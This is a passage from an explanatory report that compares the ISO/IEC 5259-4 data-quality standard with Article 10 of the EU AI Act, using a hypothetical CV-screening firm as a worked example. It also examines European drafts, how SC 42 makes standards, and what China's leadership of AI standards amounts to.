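| Assumptions, 10(2)(d) | 8.4.2 | Partly | The firm specifies its labels, but no heading concerns whether they measure the right thing |
| Availability, quantity and suitability, 10(2)(e) | 5, 7.2, 7.3 | Covered | Suitability for the task is one of the principles, and planning comes before collection |
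| Examination for bias, 10(2)(f) | 5 | Partly | The firm checks fairness against its own requirements, not against discrimination law |
| Measures against bias, 10(2)(g) | 6.4, 7.5.9 | Partly | The firm can treat bias like any other fault, but no heading concerns it |
| Gaps and shortcomings, 10(2)(h) | 6.3, 7.5.8 | Partly | The firm looks for failures to meet its own targets, not for gaps that prevent compliance with the Act |
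| Relevance, 10(3) | 5 | Covered | The principles include data appropriate to the task |
| Freedom from errors, and completeness, 10(3) | 7.5.8, 7.5.9 | Partly | The firm measures both but decides how good is good enough |
| Representativeness, 10(3) | 7.5.5 | Absent | Part 2 of the series has measures for it, but Part 4 does not oblige anyone to use them |
| Fit to the place and people, 10(4) | 7.2 | Absent | Quality depends on a "specified context", but the firm specifies it |
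| Sensitive data for finding bias, 4a(1) | 7.5.10, 7.7 | Partly | De-identification and decommissioning have clauses, but no heading concerns when a firm may use such data |

The standard covers four of the 13 requirements, partly covers seven and omits two. The ratings for bias are the least certain. The purpose statement for Part 5, on the AI Standards Hub website, gives "bias checking" as an example of the new tasks that come with Part 4. The paid clauses of Part 4 therefore probably contain some check for bias, and they may go further than the public principle on fairness.

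Other comparisons also find the most overlap in the traditional qualities of data. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) matches accuracy to the Act's words on errors, and relevance to paragraph 3 and the assessment of suitability. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) has a similar table, whose entry for bias still cites the old paragraph 5. These papers match the Act to general concepts of data quality, so they don't establish that any standard requires enough of a firm.

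*Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) argues that Part 1 of the series supports the EU's requirement for representative training data. That seems generous, because Part 1 contains terms and examples. These can help a firm describe a problem with its data, but the firm still has to decide to check for one.

Neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives figures for how representative data must be. The Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" is about as vague as a firm's own requirements, and both depend on what the system is for. However, an authority can dispute a provider's view of what is sufficient by comparing the data with the people on whom the system will be used. The standard defines quality by the firm's own requirements, so a firm that has no requirement about women can have high-quality data with no women in them.

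### Well-labelled CVs from the wrong applicants

Suppose the CV firm has corrected its labelling instructions, relabelled the affected CVs and met all its targets. It now plans to sell the system in Portugal, where it expects 45% of applicants to be women. Of its 1,000 CVs, 120 come from women and 50 from applicants in Portugal.

The firm's measurements did not reveal the problem. Data can score highly on completeness, accuracy and agreement between recruiters regardless of who wrote the CVs. The firm's balance measure compared suitable with unsuitable applicants, rather than women with men.

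The data fail paragraph 3 because they are not sufficiently representative of the applicants the system will assess. The shortage of Portuguese CVs also breaches paragraph 4 if hiring in Portugal differs in relevant ways, such as the names of qualifications. Paragraph 2 covers the firm's practices, which were also deficient if it never examined the CVs for bias. If the firm found the shortage, recorded it and went ahead anyway, its records would be good evidence against the firm.

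The shortage can also hide its own effects. Suppose the trained model judges 92% of men's CVs correctly but only 80% of women's. Its overall accuracy depends on how many of each it sees:

- On test data with the same mix as the 1,000 CVs, it is 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.80 = 90.6%.
- Among the expected applicants in Portugal, it is 0.55 × 0.92 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 86.6%.

The firm might be satisfied with 90.6%. But if women are suitable as often as men, a model could score about 80% on women's CVs by rejecting them all.

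Reporting the results separately for women would help, but the firm has too few CVs from women to do it well. If it kept a random fifth of the 1,000 CVs for testing, about 24 would be from women, perhaps five of them suitable for the job. If the model accepted four of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate with suitable women would run from 28% to 99%. If women are as rare among the Portuguese CVs as among the rest, the whole dataset contains six CVs from Portuguese women.

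The easiest fix is to give each woman's CV more weight in training. To match a group that is 45% women, the firm would count each woman's CV 3.75 times and each man's 0.625 times. This would correct the proportions, but the data would be only about as informative as 490 equally weighted CVs and would still include only six Portuguese women.

Collecting more CVs works better. Another 600 CVs from women would bring their share to 45%. If two recruiters each spent three minutes on every new CV, labelling would take 60 hours of work in total. But if all 600 came from Portugal, 84% of the women in the data would be Portuguese, compared with 5% of the men. The model could then confuse the effects of sex and country, so the firm also needs more Portuguese men. It can keep its original CVs and add a Portuguese dataset, since paragraph 3 allows datasets to be combined.

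ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives the firm several chances to notice the problem before training. The firm could write "Portugal" and "45% women" into its data requirements, then check the dataset against them when composing it. With those targets, the CVs would have failed the evaluation. But the public text doesn't require the firm to set them, and a firm that planned its data for one country and later entered another might not think to revisit the plan.

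Routine measurement can find this kind of fault. ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications, has published 18 metrics for data quality in AI, according to *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026). Tests on real datasets found gender bias and privacy risks.

### Why JTC 21 is writing its own standards

In 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, set out where international AI standards fell short of the Act. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a recruitment firm might worry about losing customers if its system is slow or inaccurate, but may never hear about the harm to an applicant whom the system wrongly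 rejects.

The public text of ISO/IEC 5259-4 largely fits this description. It protects annotators' well-being but leaves fairness towards applicants up to the organisation.

On data, the brief identifies several things that a European standard should add:

- The provider should choose its data measures in response to the risks it has identified. If the CV firm's risk assessment mentions unfair rejection of women, its data plan should contain a measure against that.
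- The standard should contain criteria for choosing metrics, and specify what evidence shows that the choice was a good one.
- It should specify methods for achieving representative, correct and complete data, and address the effects of unwanted bias.
- It should cover the origin of data in modern systems, which can be hard to trace.

The brief also points out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. This would be a serious obstacle for ISO/IEC 5259-4 if its paid clauses are written like its public ones. The brief's passage on data does not mention the 5259 series, and the brief is not the Commission's official position, but its criticism matches the weakest entries in the table above.

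JTC 21 had reached a similar conclusion by then and was already writing another standard for Article 10, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. According to DIN, that work began on 5 September 2024, eight months before CEN approved the European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-4.

StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* gives the scope of the new standard. It contains both requirements and guidance, and defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are the four properties in paragraph 3, with "correctness" in place of "free of errors". Davenport's outline of the draft as it stood on 25 June 2025 shows how it differs from ISO/IEC 5259-4:

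| Subject | prEN 18284, June 2025 draft | ISO/IEC 5259-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and planning | Clause 6, linked to Article 10(2) | Clauses 5 and 6, 7.2 and 7.3 |
| Raw data | Clause 7 | 7.4 and 7.5 |
| Labels and annotations | Clause 8 | 7.5.6, 7.5.7 and Clause 8 |
| Data that someone has tampered with | 7.10 and 8.11 | No heading |
| Removing bias | 7.11 and 8.12 | No heading |
| Release to users | Clause 9 | 7.6 |
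| Maintenance and retirement | Clause 10 | 7.7, on decommissioning only |
| Independence of test data | Clause 11 | No heading |

The clause on test data refers to "semantic independence", which presumably means that test records must differ from training records in content, not just in form. If an applicant sent the firm the same CV in German and English, a search for identical files would not find the overlap.

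The dataset draft covers bias removal only briefly and refers to prEN 18283, the standard on bias. The outline of prEN 18283 begins with how bias arises, then covers how to manage it, assess it and reduce it in both raw data and annotations. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) adds that the standard covers bias from the design of an algorithm. A firm with perfectly representative CVs could still need the standard, for example if its model gives too much weight to unbroken employment. The standard covers only bias that the provider or user did not intend.

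The European drafts also had gaps in June 2025. Davenport reported that the committee was not standardising the permission to use sensitive data, because it was a permission rather than a requirement and because nobody knew how to turn phrases like "strictly necessary" into a standard. The 2026 amendments kept that phrase when they moved the permission to Article 4a. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias and for more input on the governance and life cycle of datasets. The committee could have drawn on ISO/IEC 5259-4 for the life cycle, which is one of the standard's strongest parts.

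### What the European draft takes from the 5259 series

There is no public evidence that prEN 18284 copies passages from the 5259 series. The only international source that Davenport's outline credits is ISO 12792, on transparency, for the terminology of dataset release. But the draft covers much of the same subject matter as the series, including representativeness, relevance and completeness, which are all characteristics in Part 2.

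JTC 21 studied the series in its technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18115, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), which surveys the international standards on data and relates them to EU law. The proposal for the report cites the Commission's request for standards on the governance and quality of datasets, and is available on the website of BSI, the British standards body. CEN approved the report on 30 September 2024, within a month of the start of work on prEN 18284.

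The report refers readers to Part 2 for representativeness and bias control. One of the report's figures relates the quality characteristics in Part 2 to the AI Act to find new requirements for harmonisation. If prEN 18284 borrows from the series, it probably borrows more from Part 2 than from the Chinese-led Part 4.

Outsiders can't check this against the current draft because, as ETUC notes, ongoing projects are confidential. The working group went through both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. In February it was still adjusting them and hoped to submit them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that either draft had reached the enquiry.

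The enquiry may not go smoothly. EN 18286, the quality management standard, received 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 because too few countries voted in favour and those countries represented too small a share of the population. The committee had to work through every comment, but CEN and CENELEC still adopted a revised text less than six months after the vote, so a failed vote need not mean a long delay.

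### The case for relying on the international standard

The strongest practical argument for ISO/IEC 5259-4 is that it already exists. By early December 2026, JTC 21 had spent 27 months on prEN 18284 without publishing it. The JRC acknowledges that writing a standard from scratch takes a long time and that European committees can build on ISO and IEC texts. Delay also raises compliance costs, and the recitals to the 2026 amendments cite late standards as one reason complying with the Act had proved more burdensome than expected.

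An international standard also lets a company use one process in several markets. Standards Australia and Canada's CSA have adopted the same text as CEN and CENELEC. If the CV firm sold its system in Canada, Australia and Portugal, it could write one labelling procedure, train its recruiters once and use the same contract with labelling companies in all three countries. It would need only one copy of the standard, and could buy the cheap Estonian edition instead of the Canadian one, which costs €214 in DIN's shop.

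A separate European process could cost much more than a second document. If its annotation rules differed enough to make the firm's existing labels unusable, two recruiters would need 100 hours to reread the original 1,000 CVs. The cost would rise in proportion to the size of the dataset. JTC 21 can limit it by keeping its terms and steps close to the international ones wherever the Act allows.

The firm could also follow ISO/IEC 5259-4 everywhere and add what Article 10 requires. For Portugal, its data plan would need a comparison of the CVs with the expected applicants, a minimum number of women in the test set, a check for bias that discrimination law prohibits, and a note on why the applicants originally sent their CVs. These additions might fill two pages. The firm would still have to collect Portuguese CVs, because under paragraph 4 the right data depends on where the system will be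 used. It could therefore use one process in all three countries but would probably need more than one dataset.

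## What does "China-led" mean, and how many AI standards does China lead?

When Chinese officials call an international standard China-led, they usually mean that Chinese experts proposed it or ran the drafting. An international committee drafts the standard, and other countries can change the text and have to approve it. ISO and IEC have no official category of country-led standards, so any count depends on what it includes. In SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 5259-4, Chinese experts had led six published documents by December 2025 and were leading five unfinished ones. SAMR's figure of 78, from November 2026, also covers other committees and includes projects that have only just begun.

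### How SC 42 makes a standard

A standard usually starts when a national standards body proposes a title and scope and gives its reasons for the work. The other national bodies consult in their own countries before they vote on the proposal. For example, the British body BSI invited comments on ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 5 of the data quality series.

The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rulebook, require a majority to approve the proposal. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five national members must also promise to provide experts, so no country can develop an international standard alone. The committee then gives the project to a working group and appoints a project editor, who often comes from the country that made the proposal.

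| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies | They vote on starting the project and nominate experts |
| Working draft | Experts in the working group | They write and revise the text |
| Committee draft | National bodies | They send comments, and the working group answers them |
| Draft International Standard | National bodies | They vote over 12 weeks and can comment again |
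| Final draft | National bodies | They vote for or against over eight weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC | They publish the standard |

Suppose a draft lets one person label every record, and German experts think it should require two. Germany's standards body submits a comment that identifies the clause and proposes new wording. The editor suggests accepting the comment, rejecting it or finding a compromise, and the working group decides. If the standards body disagrees with the result, it can vote against the next draft and repeat the objection.

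A Draft International Standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Participating members are the countries that have committed to taking part and voting. Abstentions do not count. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft needs 23 votes in favour, because eight votes against would be more than a quarter. China has one vote, and any eight of the other countries could block a text it leads.

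The final draft must pass the same test. The committee's technical specifications and technical reports are easier to approve than its standards. A technical specification, which committees often use for subjects that are still developing, needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and a technical report, which only provides information, needs a simple majority.

### What an editor or a convenor can do

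The editor's main advantage is controlling the draft. Between meetings, the editor writes the group's decisions into the text and prepares an answer to each comment. Experts mostly react to the existing text, so the structure of an early draft tends to survive. If that draft divides labelling into eight steps, anyone who prefers six has to persuade the group to change it.

But the editor cannot overrule the group and gets no extra vote. Under the Directives, editors are also supposed to set aside their national point of view. This rule is hard to enforce, and the comments and ballots are probably a better safeguard.

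A convenor runs a working group by planning and chairing its meetings and judging whether the experts have reached consensus. In ISO and IEC, consensus means that no important party still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point. These duties give the convenor some influence over which proposals get meeting time and when a draft moves to the next stage. The parent committee appoints convenors for up to three years at a time and can replace them.

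Even a subcommittee chair has to answer to the members. SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2025) reports on a meeting of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, in Chengdu in November 2025. Yu Yuntao, the Chinese chair of the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, had to answer questions from Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom about what the subcommittee should cover. A special group will now clarify its scope.

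China's work on the risks of generative AI also suggests that leading a project does not mean controlling its content. Chinese experts lead SC 42's technical specification on the subject, and some of its contributors, from Alibaba Cloud, are also drafting a Chinese national standard. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), an Alibaba Cloud expert told Chinese colleagues that the drafters would borrow the international framework, but that its technical content was unlikely to be directly applicable in China and they planned to change too much for the result to count as an adoption. Part of the reason may be that any national standard has to fit local law, but China would have less need to rewrite the international text if it could dictate it.

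### Who wrote ISO/IEC 5259-4?

Fan's institute, CESI, proposed the standard with iFLYTEK, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. iFLYTEK's *China's First International Standard for AI Data Quality* (2024) dates the project's approval to August 2020. The company has an interest in taking credit, but SESEC also lists the standard among those that Chinese experts led.

GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, dates the Draft International Standard to 21 June 2023. The final draft followed in March 2024, and the standard was published in July. The experts therefore took almost three years to produce a draft for the main ballot, and the ballots and corrections took about another year.

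Little public information exists about who worked on the standard. iFLYTEK mentions votes by national bodies but does not give the results, and it does not name an editor or any other country that took part. ISO and IEC do not print drafters' names in their standards. A Chinese expert probably edited the text, since the proposer usually supplies the editor, but no public document confirms this.

The rules required at least five countries to promise experts, so Chinese experts did not write the standard alone. The rules also allowed no more than a quarter of the votes in the main ballot to be against it. The committee prepared a final draft, a stage it can skip when the previous draft needs no technical changes, so the 2023 ballot probably led to some substantive changes.

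China led this project in a committee administered by an American organisation. The final draft from ISO/IEC lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the secretariat, which circulates documents, organises ballots and has to act neutrally.

The description "China-led" also applies only to Part 4. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 2* shows that the same working group, on data, was responsible for Part 1, but SESEC does not list Part 1 among the China-led documents. The definition of data quality that fits the AI Act poorly comes from Part 1, so China is not known to have led the work on that definition.

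The standard plausibly grew out of Chinese work on data labelling. Speech recognition needs large numbers of labelled recordings, and the standard has a separate clause on labelling. But in its account, iFLYTEK names no Chinese labelling standard as a source and says only that it has always controlled the quality of its data strictly. The standard also includes image-related terms, which make it look unlike a speech company's in-house procedure. Chinese practice may well have shaped the labelling clause, but no known draft or earlier standard proves it.

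### Credit for a committee that did not exist yet

In the report by 第一财经, the National Data Administration credited the standard to China's national technical committee for data standards, known as TC609. The dates rule this out:

| Date | The standard | The Administration and TC609 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | SC 42 approves the project | Neither exists |
| 21 June 2023 | Draft International Standard | Neither exists |
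| October 2023 | | The Administration opens, and a team on data standards starts work |
| March 2024 | Final draft | |
| 24 May 2024 | | China announces TC609 |
| July 2024 | ISO and IEC publish it | |
| 28 October 2024 | | TC609 holds its first meeting |

SESEC's *China Establishes New Standardization Technical Committee for Data* reports the May announcement, and SESEC's *China’s National Data Bureau Inception* reports the October meeting. SAC/TC609's *SESEC VI Annex SACTC609 Data Standardization Report* (2025) dates the committee's formal establishment to October 2024. TC609 therefore started work three months after the standard came out. The Administration could have guided the Chinese experts for at most the last nine months of the project, after the main draft had gone to the national bodies.

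The most likely explanation is that CESI did the work and the Administration credited TC609, a newer committee that CESI also serves. CESI led the team on data standards that preceded TC609 and now runs TC609's secretariat. It also runs the secretariat of the Chinese AI committee that mirrors SC 42, and SESEC's report on that committee lists ISO/IEC 5259-4 among the committee's achievements. Some of the same people may have worked for both committees.

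TC609's field includes the work of SC 42's data group, so it has a reasonable claim to be responsible for the subject in China today. SESEC's *SAC/TC609 (Data) Announced Key Tasks for 2026* identifies Liu Liehong as both the committee's chair and the head of the Administration, so the Administration also had a reason to favour TC609.

### What SAMR's 78 standards are

Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's department of standards innovation, said at the press conference that China was leading 29 foundational standards, which apply to AI in general, and that 15 Chinese technical bodies were working on 49 more for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. SAMR calls this structure "1+N", meaning one common foundation and any number of applications. Headlines added the two figures to get 78. As reported, Sun did not say how many of the 78 standards ISO and IEC had published.

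The Chinese verb in 王's report, *yanzhi*, means to research and develop, and can describe a project at any stage. Xinhua's English version says that China "has spearheaded" the development of the standards, which makes the work sound more finished. The examples are at different stages. According to 付, a standard on using AI to run smart cities, involving experts from 16 countries, had only just become an approved project. ISO or IEC had published the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to judge when industrial equipment needs attention. SAMR described the guide to generative AI risks as a proposal.

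It is also unclear whether China leads all 49 sector standards. 王 writes that SAMR coordinates the 15 bodies in *leading* and advancing the work, while 付 writes only that they advance it. 付 may simply have shortened the wording, since the same sentence uses "lead" for the other 29 standards. But if the difference is deliberate, 付's report supports a claim that China leads 29 standards, not 78.

It is also unclear what counts as an AI standard. 付 includes published standards on water management and water data in a survey of AI applications. A standard on water data could help a water company that uses AI, but it could be just as useful to one that does not. The press reports do not list the 49 standards, so it is impossible to check how many deal mainly with AI.

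付's article also gives 78 as the number of its own national standards that China plans to translate into 12 languages. China has published foreign-language editions of a first group of 15 national AI standards. These are domestic texts that no international committee has approved. This 78 is separate from the sum of 29 and 49, which appear in the preceding clause, but is easy to confuse with it.

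### Eleven projects in SC 42

SESEC's report is more useful than the total of 78 because it names the documents. It lists everything that the Chinese committee on AI counted as Chinese-led in SC 42 in December 2025:

| Number | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5259-4 | Process for data quality | International standard | Published 2024 |
| 5392 | Structure of knowledge engineering systems | International standard | Published 2024 |
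| TS 4213 | Measuring how well models classify | Technical specification | Published 2022 |
| TS 8200 | Keeping automated AI systems controllable | Technical specification | Published 2024 |
| TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Technical report | Published 2024 |
| TR 24372 | Computational approaches in AI | Technical report | Published 2021 |
| 25623 | Describing machine learning models | International standard | In progress |
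| 4213 | Measuring performance on four kinds of task | International standard | In progress |
| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International standard | In progress |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | In progress |
| TS 42112 | Making training more efficient | Technical specification | In progress |

Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, and ISO/IEC 5259-4 is one of them. The new 4213 has the same number as the 2022 specification, so it is probably a wider replacement for it. If so, the 11 entries cover only ten subjects. Such replacements are normal practice, but they mean that one line of work can be counted twice.

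China led about 14% of the 44 documents that SC 42 had published by July 2026, and about 10% of the 48 then in progress. The shares are approximate because the figures for China are seven months older than the totals, and China may have started or finished projects since. These are substantial shares for one country among several dozen, but far from control of the committee's output.

A simple count also gives every document equal weight. A company might build its whole AI management system around ISO/IEC 42001, which is not on the Chinese list, while an overview of computing devices sets no requirements. A standard on measuring performance could become important if buyers start to cite results measured with it in contracts.

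### Why SAMR's figure is higher

SAMR's count of 29 foundational standards is the most comparable to SESEC's count of 11, since SC 42 mainly writes standards for AI in general. China could have started several projects in the eleven months between the two counts. But it is unlikely to have started the 18 needed to explain the difference, since SC 42 had only 48 projects in progress in July.

Other committees probably account for most of the gap. According to 王, the 29 cover data governance, human–computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. JTC 1 has separate subcommittees for user interfaces and for information security, and either could produce a standard on AI.

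The number of experts supports the same conclusion. Sun told CCTV that China had nearly 400 experts registered for AI work in ISO and IEC, and 155 registrations in SC 42. An expert who joins two of SC 42's groups counts twice in the second figure, so at most 155 of the nearly 400 experts work there, and more than half must be in other committees.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also writes AI standards. 呼, 杨 and colleagues (2025), in a report for the World Internet Conference, list it alongside ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. 王 and 付 both place the 29 in ISO and IEC, and the same phrase seems to cover the 49, so the high totals do not seem to come from adding ITU standards.

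Totals grow much faster when they also count standards that China took part in but did not lead. According to a Hongqiao forum briefing from November 2025, Shanghai alone has led or taken part in 53 international AI standards. If several cities counted this way, they could all include the same standard, and the sum of their totals would be a poor measure of how many China led.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
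|---|---|---|
| 6 | December 2025 | Published SC 42 documents that China led |
| 5 | December 2025 | Unfinished SC 42 documents that China was leading |
| 29 | November 2026 | Foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC, at any stage |
| 49 | November 2026 | AI standards for particular sectors, at any stage |
| 53 | November 2025 | AI standards that Shanghai led or took part in |

No comparable total exists for all the sector-specific AI standards that ISO and IEC are developing, so nobody can say what share of the world's AI standards 78 represents, or whether another country leads more of them.

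### Posts held by China and other countries

In December 2025, SC 42 had five working groups of its own, and Chinese experts convened two of them, according to SESEC. One was the data group, which wrote the 5259 series. The other dealt with computational approaches, and China also provided its secretary. This does not show that a Chinese convenor led the data group while it was writing ISO/IEC 5259-4.

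China had experts in all five of SC 42's groups, in the six it shares with other committees and in two temporary ones. This is an advantage because experts hear about proposals early and can comment on every draft, while a small country with three experts has to choose which groups to join. But each country has one vote in ballots, whether it has 155 registrations or three.

The United States holds the secretariat of SC 42 through ANSI and will provide the next chair of JTC 1, Laura Lindsay of Microsoft, whose term runs from 2027 to 2029. These posts carry more responsibility for a committee's procedure and planning than for the wording of a particular standard. The American and Chinese positions are hard to rank because a Chinese editor has more influence on the text, but only for one document.

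China has quickly gained leadership posts in other fields too. The SESEC newsletter, summarising a Chinese press briefing about the five-year plan that ended in 2025, reports 26 new secretariats, 30 more committee chairs and 486 more convenors. Within JTC 1, Chinese experts lead groups on smart cities and unmanned aircraft.

### Targets and totals

China's main target for international AI standards is to take part in developing at least 20 by 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set this target in guidelines issued in 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. The guidelines describe work on standards, including making them international, as support for the country's AI industry.

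That target was easy to meet. China has experts in every SC 42 working group, so it could pass 20 by contributing to fewer than half of the committee's unfinished projects, without leading any. SAMR now describes a more ambitious role, and 付 describes a move from "active participation" to leadership. The figure of 29 foundational standards measures something different from the target, but it would be a real advance if China leads them all.

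Within China, the guidelines call for at least 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026. By December 2025, the Chinese AI committee and a related national group had identified 344 standards for their system, including some still in development. Of these, 136 are national standards. TC609 separately aims to write or revise more than 30 national data standards by the end of 2026, including some on training datasets.

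SAMR reported that China led 285 international standards to publication in 2025, across all fields. Cheng (2026), in *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%*, reports a 26.7% increase over 2024, which implies about 225 in 2024. China also submitted 505 new proposals in 2025. The 285 include standards on new energy, traditional medicine and brain–computer interfaces, but SAMR gave no separate figure for AI.

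ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* reports 1,533 new standards in 2024. China's 225 would be about 15% of these if they were all ISO standards. The true share is probably lower, because China's total likely includes IEC standards.

Chinese totals for earlier years are hard to reconcile. The SESEC newsletter gives two figures for the same five-year plan, 1,079 international standards whose development China led and 532 whose formulation it led. The figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 510, which would leave almost nothing for the earlier years if 532 were the full total. The larger figure averages roughly 216 a year, which fits the annual figures better. The smaller one may cover only standards that began as new proposals during the plan, but the newsletter does not explain the difference.

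China still adopts far more international standards than it leads. Cheng reports that it adopted 1,510 as national standards in 2025, more than five times as many as it led to publication.

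## Does it matter that China led the standard?

China's leadership of ISO/IEC 5259-4 probably matters less than its supporters or critics suppose. The Chinese organisations that proposed the standard gained early knowledge of the text and some publicity, but following it requires nothing that only a Chinese company can supply. The public text expresses no recognisably Chinese political values. The standard's main weakness for European purposes is that it lets each organisation decide what counts as good data, but AI standards that China did not lead have similar weaknesses. Critics have better grounds for objecting to who writes such standards and how little of the drafting the public can see.

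European and Chinese officials largely agree on why standards are worth leading. Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said in October 2026 that "Europe must continue to set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) quotes him as adding that whoever sets the standards shapes future markets. A year earlier, according to SESEC, Cao Lili of the China National Institute of Standardization said that making standards international connects China's market with the world's, lowers technical barriers to trade and gives China a larger role in global governance.

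In *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021), the political scientist Tim Rühlig distinguishes four kinds of power that a country may gain from technical standards. It may profit from a standard (economic power), invoke it in a trade dispute (legal), make others depend on its technology (political) or spread its values (ideational). ISO/IEC 5259-4 seems to offer China a little economic and legal power.

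### What Chinese companies gain

If a company's usual way of working becomes the international standard, it can carry on as before while its competitors adapt. The advantage is clearest with physical products. China has persuaded 44 countries in its Belt and Road programme to recognise its standard for cast-iron pipe fittings, so a Chinese foundry can sell them the fittings it already makes. According to SESEC's summary of a briefing, Chinese authorities said this had significantly helped exports, but the summary gives no figures.

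Writing a standard for how to handle data brings a smaller advantage, because firms can fit the process around what they already do. Suppose a Chinese firm and a Portuguese firm both want to sell a hiring system to a customer in Portugal that insists on ISO/IEC 5259-4. The Chinese firm already works this way and needs 10 hours for the paperwork, while its rival needs 50 hours to rewrite its procedures. At €60 an hour, the Chinese firm makes a one-time saving of €2,400. But it would also need CVs from Portugal, which its rival may already have, and labelling 600 of them would take 60 hours, or €3,600 at the same rate.

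Chinese officials have said that standards lower exporters' costs, but they were referring to standards other than ISO/IEC 5259-4. According to 每日经济新闻, SAMR said that foreign-language editions of 15 national AI standards help to reduce certification costs for exports of computing power and large models. The languages include English, Khmer and Lao, and the subjects include server performance testing. Translating a test method could plausibly save money, since a laboratory abroad can repeat the test and might accept the original result. ISO/IEC 5259-4 already exists in English, and its public text contains no such test.

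Companies that sell data labelling are the most likely to profit. A customer can write the standard into a contract, and a supplier that helped draft it can advertise its role. iFLYTEK, which proposed the standard with CESI, had almost four years to prepare between the project's approval and the standard's publication. But experts from other countries also saw the drafts, so its advantage was mainly over companies with nobody on the committee.

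Companies can earn more in royalties from standards in some other industries. A phone maker, for example, may have to pay to use a patented invention that a telecommunications standard requires. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is less likely to require one because it doesn't prescribe particular tools or services.

The partnership between CESI and iFLYTEK is also typical of how China's standards system has been changing. In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (2021), Matt Sheehan and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, noted that the national strategy planned to give industry a larger part in a system that the state had dominated. A company's interest in publicity and a ministry's interest in influence can therefore both motivate the same proposal, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which mattered more.

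The legal advantage comes from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate purpose. China could in principle cite ISO/IEC 5259-4 against a country that demanded a very different process for data in imported products. The EU would have a good answer, because the AI Act protects people's rights and the standard leaves fairness to each organisation. The agreement covers only goods, so it might not help a company that sells its AI as an online service.

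### Could the text carry political values?

For some standards, it can matter which country leads the work. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union. If such a standard required cameras to record people's ethnicity, every country that bought compatible equipment would get that capability, even if it had not asked for it. The concern is greater when a state with a poor human rights record directs its experts' work.

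China's domestic requirements for generative AI apply political values to training data. The basic security requirements that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of these must be acceptable. The public text of ISO/IEC 5259-4 has no list of forbidden content and no such threshold.

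Several parts of the standard could still carry a value in a less obvious way:

| Part of the standard | How it could affect rights | What the public text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of quality, from Part 1 | By treating a state's wishes as the measure of good data | Each organisation sets its own requirements |
| Fairness and ethics, Clause 5 | By putting social order above individual rights | Each organisation follows its own policies |
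| Labelling specifications, Clause 8 | By prescribing categories such as ethnicity | A heading, with no such category among the defined terms |
| De-identification, Clause 7 | By leaving people easy to identify | A heading only |
| Data originators, Clause 9 | By ignoring the people whom the data describe | A note that these people can have rights |

The clauses available only in the paid text could change this assessment, particularly those on labelling and de-identification. A weak clause on de-identification would do limited harm in the EU, where data protection law applies regardless of what a voluntary standard contains. It could do more harm in a country with no such law, if a government or a large buyer treated the standard as sufficient.

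The more realistic danger is how much the standard leaves open. A government office could train a model to remove political criticism from a website. If two officials labeled posts "allowed" or "forbidden", agreed almost perfectly, documented everything and met every target, their data would be of high quality by the series' definition. The same would be true if Canada or Germany had led the project.

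### What consensus can and cannot prevent

Supporters of international standards reply that no single country can impose its values through ISO and IEC, because other countries can vote down a draft. Cao made a softer version of this argument, describing China's aim as shared prosperity through consultation and cooperation. The World Trade Organization's principles for international standards also include openness, impartiality and consensus.

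Voting protects a country only if someone there reads the draft closely. Lithuania, for example, received no comments on the European draft, so the 34 votes in CEN don't mean 34 groups of experts studied the text.

The need for consensus also affects what a standard can contain. Countries that disagree about fairness can all accept an instruction for organisations to follow their own fairness policies. They would find it much harder to agree on a minimum number of women in a dataset or a list of prohibited labels. The vagueness that makes ISO/IEC 5259-4 a poor fit for the AI Act may therefore come from the need for agreement rather than from a deliberate choice by China.

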